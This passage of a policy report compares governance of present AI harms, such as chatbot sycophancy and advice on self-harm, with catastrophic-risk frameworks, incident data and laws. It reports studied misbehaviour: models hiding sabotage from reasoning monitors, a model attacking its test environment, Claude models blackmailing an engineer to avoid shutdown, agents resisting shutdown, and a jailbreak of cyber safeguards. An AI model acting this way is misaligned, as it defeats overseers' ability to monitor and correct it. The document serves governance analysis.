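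The yearly totals also do not show a change of direction within 2025. On the same assumptions, there were about 31,000 bad responses a week in January 2024, roughly 140,000 in July 2025 and 29,000 in December 2025. Harm would have been falling steeply by the end of 2025, even though the total for that year rose. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect a rise and fall within a single period. When they allowed for rough margins of error, a simulation gave a 59 per cent chance that exposure had risen while the failure rate fell, and a 10 per cent chance that both had risen. The other 32 per cent of runs showed no clear trend.

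Even so, the estimate is more informative than the raw counts. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. Of the twelve, six were individual cases, three were safety tests and three were general reports, including one on OpenAI's estimate of how many users showed signs of suicidal thoughts. When a language model estimated the number of harms behind each entry, the total rose from 2 in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. The OECD's monitor had 8 matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025, but after Mengesha and colleagues removed duplicates and general reports, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. Depending on the method, harm grew less than twofold, nearly tenfold or more than five-thousandfold.

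### Who discovered 480 failures

Incident databases can also show how failures are discovered. In *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026) selected 480 incidents since 2020 from the AI Incident Database, excluding scams and other deliberate misuse. Companies' own monitoring had detected only 24. The other 456 (95 per cent) came to light through outsiders, such as journalists, users, researchers and regulators, or through legal proceedings. In 77.1 per cent of cases, Mumtaz and colleagues found no evidence of the monitoring that the EU's AI law requires for high-risk systems.

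Outsiders discovered 95 per cent of the failures that became public. A company that finds a fault and quietly repairs it has little reason to tell a journalist. If companies had found and fixed another 4,560 faults without publicity, outsiders would have discovered only 9 per cent of the total. The number of private repairs is unknown, so the study cannot show how well companies monitor their products.

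The monitoring figure is weaker still. Mumtaz and colleagues used software to search the incident reports and their metadata for signs of monitoring, and they have not yet compared its results with expert judgements. A journalist writing about a chatbot's dangerous advice may not mention the company's monitoring, even if it is careful. Mumtaz and colleagues also treated missing evidence inconsistently. They classed 92 per cent of the relevant incidents as having too little evidence to judge under the EU's data protection law, but called missing evidence of monitoring "non-compliance" under its AI law.

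That word is also misleading because the AI law's duties for high-risk systems did not yet apply when the incidents occurred, and many of the systems may have been outside the EU or the high-risk category.

Mumtaz and colleagues found that 87.5 per cent of the incidents companies detected themselves showed at least partial compliance with the monitoring rule, compared with 5.3 per cent of other incidents. They acknowledge that well-run companies may be better at both detection and compliance. But they also used the way an incident was detected as one sign of whether the company had monitored its system. Much of the gap may therefore come from how they defined compliance, and the gap is poor evidence that better monitoring would improve anything else.

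When an AI failure becomes public, someone outside the company has usually exposed it. A keyword search of the incidents suggests that 57.5 per cent led to some kind of recall, suspension or removal, mostly after the harm had occurred. Companies can evidently withdraw a faulty system, but outside pressure often comes first.

### Unstudied, unmanaged and managed risks

Some of these harms need more research, while others need someone to act on what researchers already know. The table sorts the main examples, though the boundaries are a matter of judgement.

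| Risk | Public evidence | Who manages it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing safeguards in products built on another firm's model | Very little | The business that sells the product | Largely unstudied |
| Costly mistakes by business agents | Scattered accounts | The developer and its customer | Largely unstudied |
| Dangerous advice about self-harm | Developers' figures, research and lawsuits | Developers, with courts acting afterwards | Studied, poorly managed |
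| Wrongful arrests after a face match | Individual cases | Police forces, with courts acting afterwards | Studied, poorly managed |
| Errors and bias in hospital software | Surveys of testing, fewer of results | Hospitals and, for some products, regulators | Partly managed |
| Discrimination by hiring software | Research and court cases | Employment regulators and courts | Partly managed |
| Crashes of driverless cars | Crash reports and mileage | Road-safety regulators | Managed |

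A risk is managed, though not necessarily eliminated, when an institution has the power to intervene and enough information to know when it should. For driverless cars, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration requires companies to report crashes. Waymo, the largest American operator, has announced that its cars had travelled more than 200 million miles by February 2026, so anyone can compare the number of crashes with the distance driven. Mengesha and colleagues could only approximate this kind of calculation for chatbots. Making it possible for driverless cars did not require a new AI agency.

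A risk can go unmanaged even where a regulator exists, if the product falls outside its remit. By May 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration had approved no chatbot to diagnose or treat a mental health disorder. Yet in one survey cited by Mengesha and colleagues, 35 per cent of Americans aged 18 to 49 used AI tools for mental health support at least once a week. Most people who use a chatbot this way choose a general-purpose product not sold as a medical device, so the usual checks on medical devices do not protect them.

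Fraud is difficult to place in the table. Bengio and colleagues found that AI-generated scams and blackmail are well documented, but that there is still limited systematic data on how common they are. Mengesha and colleagues tried to estimate trends in deepfake scams and cyberattacks but had to leave both unclassified. Criminals do not report their attempts, and victims rarely report the ones that fail. Banks and police already manage fraud, but neither can easily tell whether AI is making attempts more successful or only more frequent.

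The law already covers discrimination by hiring software, but victims have trouble using it. In May 2025 a federal judge in California allowed applicants aged 40 and over to pursue a collective claim against Workday, which makes software that other companies use to screen job applications. Workday denies discrimination. The claim relies on a federal law from 1967, so it did not require new rules on AI. But the applicants needed a reason to suspect the software, and Derek Mobley, who brought the case, had applied for more than a hundred jobs through Workday's system without success.

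## What company policies and laws cover

Besides relying on older laws, developers and legislators have written rules specifically for AI. Developers' most detailed risk plans cover catastrophes, and several laws now require developers to publish such plans. Separate, mostly shorter rules cover companion chatbots. The European Union has postponed its main requirements for AI systems used in hiring and medicine.

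### How a frontier safety framework works

In a frontier safety framework, a developer names a risk and sets a capability threshold, the point at which a model could make that risk serious. The developer also states what safeguards a model past the threshold needs and who decides whether they are good enough for release. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with such a framework, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and South Korea's Naver, but no Chinese company.

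OpenAI went through these steps with its model GPT-6 Astra in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is meant to prevent "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It has two thresholds for each risk. A model is rated "High" if it could make known routes to such harm much easier, and it then needs safeguards before release. A model is rated "Critical" if it could open new routes, and it then needs safeguards during development as well. In cybersecurity, a model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a broad goal.

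On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the tests that followed. Astra scored perfectly on a benchmark of known software flaws, but it might have seen those flaws in training. Staff therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, all disclosed between June and August. During the test, Astra also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In other trials, it broke out of a hardened browser to run commands on the computer, and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account. OpenAI concluded that Astra had crossed the Critical threshold.

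OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it added safeguards. It trained the model to refuse more requests, limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers, and added monitoring that can stop the model in the middle of a task. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of the monitoring at about 20 per cent. OpenAI also used traps modelled on the Hugging Face break-in to test whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving its task. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without its usual safeguards, did so in 56 per cent of tests, and Astra did so in none.

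In tests with jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into helping, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden cyber requests, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI did not publish a required refusal rate for Astra. If each attempt were independent, an attacker who tried ten different jailbreaks would have a 59 per cent chance that at least one worked (1 − 0.915¹⁰). Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker would also have to get past OpenAI's filters and account checks. Whether 91.5 per cent is enough depends on those other safeguards.

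OpenAI's leaders decided that the safeguards were sufficient and released Astra on 3 September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that when testers told the model to hide sabotage from monitors that read its written reasoning, it sometimes succeeded. This monitoring, one of the safeguards, had therefore become less dependable as the model became more capable.

The framework led OpenAI to hold back a valuable product for weeks. But OpenAI set the threshold, ran most of the tests and judged the result. According to Constantin, it was already rewriting the framework in August. It does not appear to have published a finished new version by early December.

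### Which risks the companies track

In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet legal requirements in California and the EU. It also kept its *Preparedness Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) calls the foundation of its approach. The table compares both documents with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), revised in July, and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), revised in April.

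| Document | Risks with capability thresholds | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI that improves itself | Not tracked |
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control | Included, but with no thresholds |
| Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | Not tracked as a separate risk |
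| Google | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; automated AI research; AI that could evade oversight | Included, with one "exploratory" threshold |

None of the four has a threshold for harm to users' mental health. The entries on manipulation come closest, but they were written for other harms, such as OpenAI's examples of influence operations and election interference. OpenAI has not yet developed a way to estimate the probability or severity of manipulation, and it thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing before release.

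Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) reports that Google added harmful manipulation to its AI risk document in September 2025 and developed new tests with human participants. A model reaches Google's threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts and this could reasonably result in severe harm. That could describe a chatbot that draws a lonely user into a delusion. But Google classes manipulation as misuse, which requires somebody who wants to cause harm, and the chatbot's user and developer may both mean well. Google also argues that costly security for the model is not justified, because harm from manipulation develops slowly and society can defend itself.

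The companies address mental health outside their catastrophic risk frameworks. In October 2025 OpenAI announced that it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to its standard safety tests, and it reports that Astra applies age-appropriate limits more consistently for users under 18. Anthropic leaves risks other than catastrophe to its usage policy and its research on societal impacts, and Google has a broader set of responsibility practices. These policies may protect users well, but they do not link test results to release decisions as the frameworks do, so outsiders cannot tell how many dangerous answers to a suicidal user would delay a launch.

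A company may take seriously risks that its framework leaves out. Anthropic's framework has no threshold for cyberattacks, yet the company delayed its Mythos-class models because of that risk. Companies can hold back a product over a danger outside their framework, including a danger to users' mental health, but they have not promised to.

The 2026 revisions added some less extreme risks. Google introduced "tracked capability levels" for harm that is significant but not severe, such as a smaller chemical attack, or a model stealthy enough that Google cannot rule out that it would undermine human control. A model that reaches one of these levels needs an assessment of the remaining risk before release. Google has so far set these levels only for weapons and misalignment, although the method would also allow one for harm to users.

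### Anthropic's change of approach

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in September 2023 and committed to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did. It dropped that commitment in February 2026. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it cannot promise to follow the recommendations alone. It argues that if a careful developer pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. It says this has not happened yet.

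Some conditional promises to delay remain. Anthropic says it will delay as needed if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, or if its competitors all have strong safeguards that it has yet to match. It counts a model as highly capable if the model could replace all its researchers at competitive cost or has helped to double the rate of AI progress. METR's central estimate of the current speed-up is also about a doubling, so the definition already matters. In July Anthropic clarified that the threshold is not crossed if AI is only maintaining a rate of progress that would otherwise have slowed.

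thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the rewrite broke promises on which people had relied when making important decisions. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, replies in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company could always revise the policy, although it was easy to get the impression that it had tied its own hands. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from a research centre on AI governance, prefers honesty about the constraints to commitments that a company won't keep.

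GovAI has a point, but the new approach creates another problem. If two companies have equally dangerous models, each can argue that releasing its own adds little risk because the other's is already available, and each release justified this way makes the argument more convincing. Google also allows such comparisons when deciding whether a risk is acceptable. Anthropic tries to limit the problem by promising to state the absolute level of risk as well, and its board and an independent trust must approve any risk report that relies heavily on the comparison.

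### SaferAI's scores

In December 2025 SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management, published scores for all twelve frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scores each one on 65 criteria drawn from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, scored lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it matched the best of the twelve frameworks on every criterion.

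| Part of risk management | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Finding risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating them | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing them | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The large gap in governance is notable because other industries worked out decades ago how to appoint a risk officer or run an internal audit, and neither requires a breakthrough in AI research. Yet seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero. By contrast, even the imaginary company reaches only 39 per cent on analysis, which suggests that nobody in the industry yet knows how to do it well.

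SaferAI's researchers scored every company below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate. They wanted each company to state a probability and a severity, so that outsiders could check whether its safeguards brought the risk below that limit. Companies instead used words such as "severe" and "acceptable". When describing pauses in development, they used phrases such as "may consider", which make a commitment hard to break because it only requires the company to consider a pause.

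Most of the twelve scored near zero on looking for unknown risks. A company that tests only for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control could miss a new kind of catastrophe. It could also miss the next unexpected harm to current users, just as nobody predicted that flattering chatbots would encourage delusions.

The scores have limits. SaferAI assessed what companies had written rather than what they do, so a company with good practices and a short document would score badly. Some of the researchers had also helped write the proposal that the criteria came from. Aviation is a demanding comparison for a field this young, and Ziosi and colleagues point out that most standards for managing AI risk predate general-purpose models. The companies have also changed their documents since the assessment. For example, Anthropic's 2026 policy added a requirement that the company publish a risk report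 every three to six months.

Even allowing generously for all this, 18 per cent is low. Most formal policy on advanced models addresses catastrophic risk, and that policy is still weak. Shifting attention to present harms would therefore take it away from a problem that companies do not have under control.

### The EU's two tracks

The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024, but its parts apply at different times. One set of rules covers high-risk systems, meaning AI used in listed areas such as hiring, credit and policing, or built into regulated products such as medical devices. Another covers general-purpose models, with extra duties for models that pose systemic risk, meaning they are capable enough to cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

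In July 2026, an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk track (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, *National Law Review*, July 2026). The table shows the new dates.

| Part of the Act | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practices, including some harmful manipulation | February 2025 | In force since then |
| Duties for general-purpose models, including those with systemic risk | August 2025 | In force since then |
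| European Commission's power to enforce those duties | August 2026 | In force since then |
| Duties for high-risk systems in listed areas | August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk systems built into regulated products | August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information from developers of newer models and fine them up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

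For more than a year, the EU will be able to fine a developer for failing to assess the risk of a large-scale cyberattack, but it will not yet be able to fine a software company for selling a hiring tool without the risk management, human oversight and record-keeping that the AI Act will later require. Applicants rejected by such a tool can still use equality and data protection law, but they have to discover the problem and complain. The Act's high-risk duties would require the seller to look for the problem first.

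The Commission proposed the delay because the technical standards companies need to comply were late and businesses had complained about the burden, not because of fear of catastrophe. The high-risk track is also harder to start because it covers far more companies than the other one.

Developers can show that they are meeting the systemic-risk duties by following a code of practice. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. The code names four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. OpenAI tracked persuasion in its first framework in 2023 but dropped it in April 2025, when it promised a "sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most" in *Our updated Preparedness Framework*. A year later, OpenAI included manipulation in the document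 it wrote for regulators. The law therefore seems to have led the company to list the risk again, though it has not yet led to a threshold for it.

The code also covers some harms to individuals. A signatory that learns its model was involved in a person's death has ten days to send the AI Office a first report, or fifteen days if the model was involved in serious harm to someone's physical or mental health. A suicide after long conversations with a chatbot could qualify, if the developer learns of it and accepts that the model played a part. But outside the listed areas, the Act requires little of a companion chatbot beyond telling people that they are talking to a machine.

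### State laws on catastrophe and on companion chatbots

California and New York have each passed one law on catastrophic risk and another on companion chatbots. The catastrophic-risk laws apply mainly to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue whose models took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train.

| Law | In force | Harm it addresses | Main reporting duty | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
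| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident | Critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | The same, after amendments; the original bill set 100 people | Safety incidents within 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for a repeat |
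| California, SB 243 | January 2026 | Suicide and self-harm, and sexual content shown to children | Yearly count of referrals to crisis services, from July 2027 | Users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation |
| New York's companion law | November 2025 | Suicide and self-harm | None | Up to $15,000 a day |

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows the state to fine them for breaking it. This approach is flexible because legislators don't have to predict which safeguards will work, but it also makes the quality of the frameworks much more important. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that it remains legally unclear what would count as a violation. Vague wording makes it easier for a company to argue that it didn't commit one, so developers take on more legal risk when they make precise promises. A million-dollar fine is also small for companies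 of this size.

The "one incident" requirement in SB 53 does much to separate the two agendas because it excludes dispersed harm, however large the total. An attack that was planned with a model's help and killed 51 people would be over the threshold, but a thousand suicides in separate homes would not be, even if a chatbot contributed to all of them. The law also counts only harm that arises in certain ways, such as through weapons, cyberattacks or a model escaping its developer's control.

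California passed SB 243 to address part of that dispersed harm. A company that runs a companion chatbot must have a procedure for keeping it from encouraging suicide or self-harm and for referring users in danger to a crisis line, and must publish the details of that procedure. If the company knows that a user is a child, it must also remind the child at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. Customer-service bots and most characters in video games are exempt.

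SB 243, the law on companion chatbots, lets users sue if a violation has injured them, while only the attorney general can enforce the framework duties in SB 53, the law on catastrophic risk. But SB 243 requires much less planning. Companies do not have to look for new kinds of harm, set a limit on dangerous answers or test a model against that limit before release. The law addresses a danger that had already led to lawsuits, and a company could comply fully and still fail to notice a new one.

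The law's yearly reports will give researchers some information they lack, because the number of crisis referrals is a rough guide to how often users are in danger. But a chatbot that fails to recognise distress makes few referrals, so the worst product might report the lowest figure. Regulators would need to know how many users in danger the chatbot missed, which is harder to measure and which the law does not require companies to report.

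### The bills before Congress

No federal law yet covers frontier models in this way. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published in December 2026 by the AI policy news outlet Transformer, describes three major proposals. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and would leave stricter state laws in place. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make developers get approval before releasing an advanced model.

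The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, goes furthest in combining prevention with compensation. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. Evaluators can look beforehand for disasters too large for the threat of damages to deter, while lawsuits can still address faults that appear only after months of ordinary use. The evaluators' records could also help a victim prove what the developer knew.

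Such a law would most obviously apply to the Hugging Face break-in. Evaluators inside OpenAI might have noticed that the test was poorly isolated, and Hugging Face, as a third party, would have had a clear claim. A teenager harmed by a chatbot would have a weaker claim, because the law might not count a user as a third party or a flattering answer as an action. Unless Congress widened that wording, bereaved families would still depend mainly on state law and ordinary product liability. Most of the draft's measures would take effect only 18 months after it became law.

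## Managing both kinds of risk in practice

Whatever the law requires, a developer's staff have to decide which tests to run before a release, whose warnings to act on and when to withdraw a product. In April 2025 OpenAI released a ChatGPT update that did well in most of the company's checks but flattered users so heavily that OpenAI withdrew it within days. The company published two accounts of what went wrong, which outsiders can use to consider whether the methods developers use for catastrophic risks would have worked better.

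### The GPT-4o update

The update changed GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how staff adjust such a model by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals reflect, among other things, whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. Changing how much each signal counts can therefore change how the model responds in general.

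OpenAI combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, the chatbot's memory and newer data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement). The ratings probably made this worse by favouring agreeable answers.

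| Check before release | Result | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability, behaviour and personality | Generally good | Too narrow to detect sycophancy |
| Safety tests | Did not stop the release | Mostly about malicious users, though they included questions on suicide and health |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the update | Ratings could not separate flattery from help |
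| Experts trying the model by hand | Some thought it "felt" slightly off | OpenAI gave their impressions too little weight |
| Test for sycophancy | None | OpenAI had not built one into the release process |

People at OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time. Researchers there were already studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not yet part of the release process. When the expert testers raised doubts, OpenAI had only their impressions to weigh against good scores and satisfied trial users, and it chose to launch.

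The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. The new version validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see from early use and feedback that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's first explanation, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

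In its longer account on 2 May, OpenAI said the launch was "the wrong call". It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block future releases over bad behaviour even if the only evidence was a tester's judgement. OpenAI did not announce until October 2025 that it would make tests for emotional reliance and mental health emergencies standard, about six months after the withdrawal and two months after the suicide of Adam Raine became news. Researchers inside the company had therefore been working on the problem for at least half a year before testing for it became routine.

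### What a catastrophic-risk process would have changed

OpenAI already had a process for catastrophic risk in April 2025, but it covered dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and did not list sycophancy. The update mainly changed how an existing model responded to users. OpenAI had removed persuasion from its framework that same month, but keeping it might not have helped, since a model can be sycophantic without changing anyone's mind.

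OpenAI's method for making decisions about catastrophic risk would have been more useful for the GPT-4o update than its list of dangers. In 2026 it delayed GPT-6 Astra because it could not rule out that the model had crossed a threshold for cyberattacks. By the same standard, testers' doubts should have delayed the GPT-4o update, because nobody had measured sycophancy, so nobody could rule it out. Applying that standard to every vague impression would cause frequent delays at a company that had released five major updates to GPT-4o in less than a year. But a few days might have been enough for staff to write conversations in which a user describes a delusion or a reckless plan, and to compare the old model's answers with the new one's.

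Ordinary risk management starts with who will use a product and how, so it might have revealed the missing test earlier than an approach that starts with a list of catastrophes. OpenAI admitted that deeply personal advice had not been a primary focus, although people had begun to use ChatGPT for it much more than they had a year earlier. Ziosi and colleagues warn that new safety practices for frontier AI may undermine established risk management methods.

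OpenAI could also correct this mistake after release by restoring the old model for everyone in about a day, although some users may have acted on bad advice in the meantime. The company could not take back instructions for a weapon once somebody had copied them. Developers can therefore use the same rule for both risks, delaying release when they cannot rule out serious harm, but they need much more evidence before release when a mistake would be permanent.

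### Whether alignment training carries over

Anthropic found with its Claude 4 models that it could not rely on training against one kind of misbehaviour to prevent others. The models' safety training consisted mostly of ordinary conversations, which had been enough for chatbots. But once the models could use tools and act for themselves, they sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down.

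In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested whether different kinds of extra training would make Claude Sonnet 4 misbehave less often. They used three fictional situations that gave the model a goal and an unethical way to achieve it, which was to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They measured the amount of training in tokens, the fragments of words that models process.

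| Extra training | Amount | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Such examples, with fuller ethical reasoning | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More of these reasoned examples | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The last result is the most relevant to managing both kinds of risk. In this training, the model only advised users who faced a dilemma, yet its own conduct improved when it could act. This method needed about one twenty-eighth as much data as training on examples that closely resembled the test. It also did better on a broader automated assessment of misbehaviour, whereas training on those examples had not improved results on separate audits.

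The quality of the advice mattered more than its subject. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how the company wants the model to behave and why. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped that step, misbehaviour rose to 19 per cent. In another of their experiments, training a model on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent. In tests on a smaller model, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

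These experiments did not test whether learning to avoid blackmail makes a chatbot less flattering or safer for a suicidal user. Kutasov and colleagues also do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to game its rewards if its training encouraged gaming. The GPT-4o update had a closely related problem, since OpenAI had rewarded the model for answers that people liked. A model with well-reasoned principles might still learn to flatter if its developer kept rewarding flattery.

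A study by Chloe Li and colleagues on the Anthropic Fellows Program suggests that the reasons given in training data affect how a model generalises. According to The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better*, the researchers trained two identical models to express the same preferences about cheese, after first training one on documents that attributed those preferences to pro-American values and the other on documents that attributed them to affordability. The first model then took more pro-American positions on policy, while the second preferred accessible products in art and fashion. The method also cut misbehaviour by an agent facing shutdown from 54 to 7 per cent in one model and from 68 to 5 per cent in another. The researchers studied only this form of misalignment and did not test whether the effect survived reinforcement learning.

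In December 2026, Lindsey gave a less hopeful assessment from inside Anthropic, writing in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the May results, which showed that some training carries over and some does not. Developers therefore cannot treat good behaviour in an agent test as evidence of good behaviour in conversations with vulnerable users, or the reverse.

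Fixing each alignment failure separately may become easier. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Claude worked without human help on ten kinds of failure, one at a time, and improved benchmark results for all ten without reducing the models' abilities. If these improvements hold in real use, developers will have less need for training that carries over from one kind of failure to others. They will still have to notice each problem and find a way to measure it, which OpenAI had not done for sycophancy in GPT-4o.

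### Incident reports, monitoring and outside audits

Incident reports can help manage both kinds of risk. They can show that the same fault is harming users of several products, and reports of near misses, such as the Hugging Face break-in, can warn of a catastrophe. But fewer than 30 per cent of the 24 countries assessed in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, published the assessment in November.

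Strauss and colleagues compare the reporting they want with that of American banks, which must report suspicious transactions to the government. The law protects banks from civil suits over reports made in good faith, keeps the reports confidential, and penalises banks that fail to file. A similar law could make AI companies more willing to report, although confidential reports would do little for victims or independent researchers. Reporting would still fail to catch a delusion that builds up gradually, or a catastrophe that comes without a near miss.

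Monitoring after release caught the GPT-4o fault within days. It can also show whether agents exceed their permissions in real work, which matters to people worried about loss of control. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models which often reason about a test's purpose obeyed warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, the opposite of what the company had expected. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in use, so the tests were useful for comparing models even where they gave inaccurate rates of misbehaviour.

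User feedback is a poor way to detect harms that people enjoy at the time, such as flattery. Developers also monitor the written reasoning of agents, but it is becoming less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic's interpretability team is therefore working on ways to monitor a model's internal activity directly. Better monitors of this activity could in principle help with any behaviour the model does not reveal in words, but a company still cannot monitor copies that other people run on their own computers.

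Outside audits reduce the need to trust what a developer says about itself, as long as auditors can examine the product people will actually use. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute took six hours to find a jailbreak that got past GPT-5.5's safeguards against cyber misuse. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final version before release. OpenAI also did not have to follow the institute's advice.

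Frequent updates cause the same difficulty for the deployment-risk agenda. Evaluators who audited GPT-4o at its launch in May 2024 would have learned little about the version that flattered people eleven months later. Evaluators who work inside a company could follow such changes as they happen. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Dario Amodei wants independent evaluators to have access like an employee's. An evaluator with that access at OpenAI in April 2025 might have heard the expert testers' doubts before the update was released. But an evaluator hired to look for bioweapon risks may not recognize a dangerous answer to a depressed teenager, so each agenda needs its own specialists on the audit team.

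### Access to usage data

Outside researchers could study both kinds of risk more closely if companies gave them data on how people use AI. Strauss and colleagues propose a scheme modelled on the disclosure of trades in financial markets. For high-risk uses, a company would provide three streams of data through a secure connection:

- records of events, with protection for users' privacy;
- traces of what the system did, including its inputs, outputs and steps;
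- details of the model, such as its version, training methods and known limitations.

Approved academics would receive limited samples. Accredited auditors would see more after signing confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand whatever they needed. Legal protection would encourage companies to share and researchers to investigate. Strauss and colleagues expect this to require little technical work because software for tracking AI systems already produces records in similar formats.

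With such data, researchers could have compared conversations before and after the GPT-4o update and linked the change to a particular version. They could also look for bias, addictive patterns of use, or early signs of a jailbreak that might allow a catastrophe. The data would not cover what people did after they closed the chatbot.

Privacy protection affects the two agendas differently. The scheme relies on differential privacy, which adds random noise so that nobody can tell whether a particular person is in the data. In a common version, each person changes a count by at most one, and the average size of the error is

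1 ÷ ε,

where a smaller ε gives stronger privacy. If ε is 0.1, the average error is 10. That hardly affects a count of 50,000 flattering conversations, but it could completely hide three attempts to build a weapon. Academics with protected samples could therefore study common harms well, while the search for rare and extreme misuse would depend mainly on auditors and regulators with fuller access.

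### Sorting risks by urgency and consequence

No organisation can give every risk equal attention. The World Internet Conference suggests judging each situation by its urgency and its potential consequences. Urgency depends on how much harm is already occurring, how fast it can spread and how long people have to intervene. Consequences depend on how far the harm could reach, how long it would last and whether anyone could reverse it. The placement of the examples below is illustrative.

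| Urgency | Potential consequences | Main response | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Fairly local | Contain the harm quickly | Criminals use an AI-generated voice to impersonate an official |
| Lower | Widespread and cumulative | Monitor over the long term and adjust early | Students learn less because they rely on AI |
| High | Widespread and hard to reverse | Test before release and prepare to intervene | A model helps someone design a pathogen |
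| Lower | Local and easy to correct | Manage routinely and review periodically | An office assistant makes small mistakes in summaries |

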